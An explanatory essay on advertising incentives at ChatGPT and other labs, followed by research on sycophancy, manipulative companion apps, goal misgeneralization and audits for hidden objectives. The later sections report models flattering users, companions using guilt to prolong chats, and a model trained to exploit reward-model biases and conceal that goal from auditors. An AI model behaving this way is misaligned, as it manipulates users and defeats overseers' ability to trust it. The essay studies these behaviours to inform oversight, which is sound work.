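OpenAI announced its plans for advertising on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, and began testing ads in the United States the following month. Ads appear for adults on the free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month at launch. In the first tests, OpenAI labeled the ads, put them below the answer, and kept them away from subjects such as health and politics. People who don't want ads can pay for a higher plan or, according to OpenAI's notice of the test, stay on the free plan and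 accept fewer messages a day.

OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. Its US pilot passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks (Babu, *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*, 2026). In August, the company announced an expansion to 31 European countries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026), and OpenAI said annualized ad revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of the month (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). Rijo counted 63 countries on OpenAI's list by September 24 (*OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, 2026). In October, OpenAI introduced a visual ad format and reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

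OpenAI's goals are higher still, at $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). The August rate of $1 billion a year is about $83 million a month. If no month from February through August brought in more than that, OpenAI had earned at most about $580 million from ads by the start of September. It would then have needed about $480 million a month, nearly six times the August rate, to reach its 2026 goal.

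That gap matters because it puts pressure on the promises OpenAI made in January. Under one of its five advertising principles, OpenAI pursues advertising "always in support of" its mission, by making AI more widely available. The mission rules out almost no ads, since any profitable ad could pay for someone's free access. Two other principles are more useful, because OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it puts user trust and user experience ahead of revenue. The second commits OpenAI in advance to one side of a tradeoff, which missions rarely do.

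OpenAI separates ads from answers much as Google separates ads from organic results. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that an ad system built on a custom language model infers what a person wants from several messages and runs an auction among advertisers. The assistant's own training does not have to involve any of this. OpenAI also promises in the Model Spec never to use system messages in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity, which closes one route for advertisers to influence answers.

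Revenue can also shape an assistant through launch decisions, even if it is never one of the reward signals. Most advertisers now pay per click or bid for outcomes such as purchases, so OpenAI gains from conversations that lead to buying something, whatever their length. For example, users might rate two versions of ChatGPT equally, but one ends its answers about products with a tempting follow-up question, so people send 20% more messages about shopping and ad revenue from those conversations rises by about the same amount. If the people who choose between the versions can see that revenue figure, it can affect which one they launch. OpenAI's principles don't cover whether they can see it. Google's ads side pressed for more queries even though advertisers couldn't buy a higher organic ranking.

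OpenAI told Reuters in March that it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics", and it wrote in August that its measures of trust and relevance had stayed strong. It gave no figures either time. Outsiders could run a partial check by randomly assigning free accounts to keep ads or opt out, asking both groups identical questions, and counting how often the answers recommend brands that advertise. A difference would be strong evidence against the promise. If there were no difference, the check could still have missed the follow-up questions in the example, because both groups would have the same model.

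### How other labs describe engagement and revenue

Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have each made statements that bear on the same choices.

| Lab | Mission | On engagement or revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI | Its 2026 constitution for Claude rejects engagement that people wouldn't choose on reflection. In February 2026 it promised to keep Claude free of ads |
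| Google | To organize the world's information | It sells ads in its AI search results. In January 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said it had no plans for ads in the Gemini app |
| Meta | To build the future of human connection | Since December 2025 it has used conversations with Meta AI to personalize posts and ads in many countries |
| xAI | To understand the universe | In August 2025 its founder, Elon Musk, told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions |

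Anthropic and OpenAI make the best comparison because both missions are about how advanced AI will affect the world, and neither mentions income. In its constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted, caring friend is. It also doesn't want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. Yet in their guidelines, the two companies largely agree in rejecting flattery and compulsive use.

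Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about ads, and their customers explain the disagreement better than their missions do. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and programmers, who pay for what they use. OpenAI has to cover the cost of serving a vast number of people who pay nothing. Someone who knew only those facts in 2025 could probably have guessed which company would sell advertising first.

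An assistant can serve a commercial objective even if it is completely candid and flatters no one. Under Meta's policy, a person who asks Meta AI about hiking may later see ads for boots on Instagram, because the conversation supplies data to a ranking system already optimized for its own objectives.

### Tests of flattery and clinginess

Outside tests suggest that sycophancy is common across labs. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how 11 leading models responded to descriptions of things people had done and requests for advice. The models endorsed the person's actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, including in cases that involved deception or harm to others. In the paper's experiments, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing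 to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

Those last two results matter most for a lab's incentives, because ratings would push a reward model toward flattery and a launch metric based on repeat use would reward it too. The similarity across companies also suggests that a shared training method matters more than any company's mission. Anthropic's researchers had found evidence of the ratings mechanism in 2023, when both human raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. But Cheng and colleagues tested finished models, so their results can't establish which part of the training caused the flattery in each.

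Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, have a stronger reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of six popular apps. The companions answered more than a third of them with tactics such as guilt, neediness or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

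One of the six, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies. Its makers had a different purpose, so in this case a stated mission would have helped an outsider predict the app's behavior. However, the companies behind the other five may not have trained their companions to give clingy replies. A model trained on many romantic conversations might reply that way unless someone trains it not to, and a company that saw its message counts rise would have had little reason to intervene.

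### When a model learns a different goal

Even complete knowledge of the reward signals might not reveal what a model has learned to optimize, because different internal rules can produce the same high scores in training. One reason OpenAI gives for its models departing from the Model Spec is that a model can produce the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons" and then behave differently in a new situation.

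*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) shows that an AI system can learn a different goal from the one it was trained to pursue. The researchers rewarded an AI player for reaching a coin in a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the player often ran past it to the right-hand end, skillfully avoiding obstacles on the way. It had learned to go right, even though the training objective was always to reach the coin.

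With an assistant, the two rules might be "give a correct answer" and "give an answer that the rater will think is correct". Both rules earn the same reward when raters can spot mistakes. If raters can check 95% of the answers, the rules differ only in the remaining 5%, where the second earns at least as much as the first, so training does not favor honesty. An outsider who had the lab's code, its mission statement and the weight it gave each training signal would still not know which rule the model had learned.

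This is less of a problem for feeds, because anyone who reads X's formula can see what its model's predictions are used for. An assistant's answers come directly from the trained model, with no such formula in between.

### Audits for hidden objectives

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could discover what a model had learned. The researchers trained a model to please reward models, a goal its users wouldn't want. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting many of these biases and trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

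The resulting model put chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong. It also exploited biases that it had encountered only in text and that training had never rewarded. This is good evidence that it had learned a general goal and not just a collection of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data for suspicious documents, probed the model with unusual prompts, and used a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

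The public is in the fourth team's position with ChatGPT, as most auditors are with feeds. But the comparison rests on four teams, all of which knew there was something to find. The researchers had also planted the objective, and doing so left traces in the training data that a goal arising by accident might not leave.

A 2026 follow-up makes the value of access less clear. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it would not disclose, such as deferring to users or favoring a country. They gave an AI agent different sets of tools to investigate the models. Tools for looking inside a model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only required chatting with the model, especially those that used other AI models to write varied prompts.

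This suggests that the fourth team might have done better by asking more questions and stranger ones, which any outsider can do. The behavior was also easier to detect in models trained on invented documents, like the one in the 2025 experiment, than in models trained on examples of the behavior. Training on thumbs-up ratings is closer to training on examples, because a rating rewards an answer without describing what was good about it.
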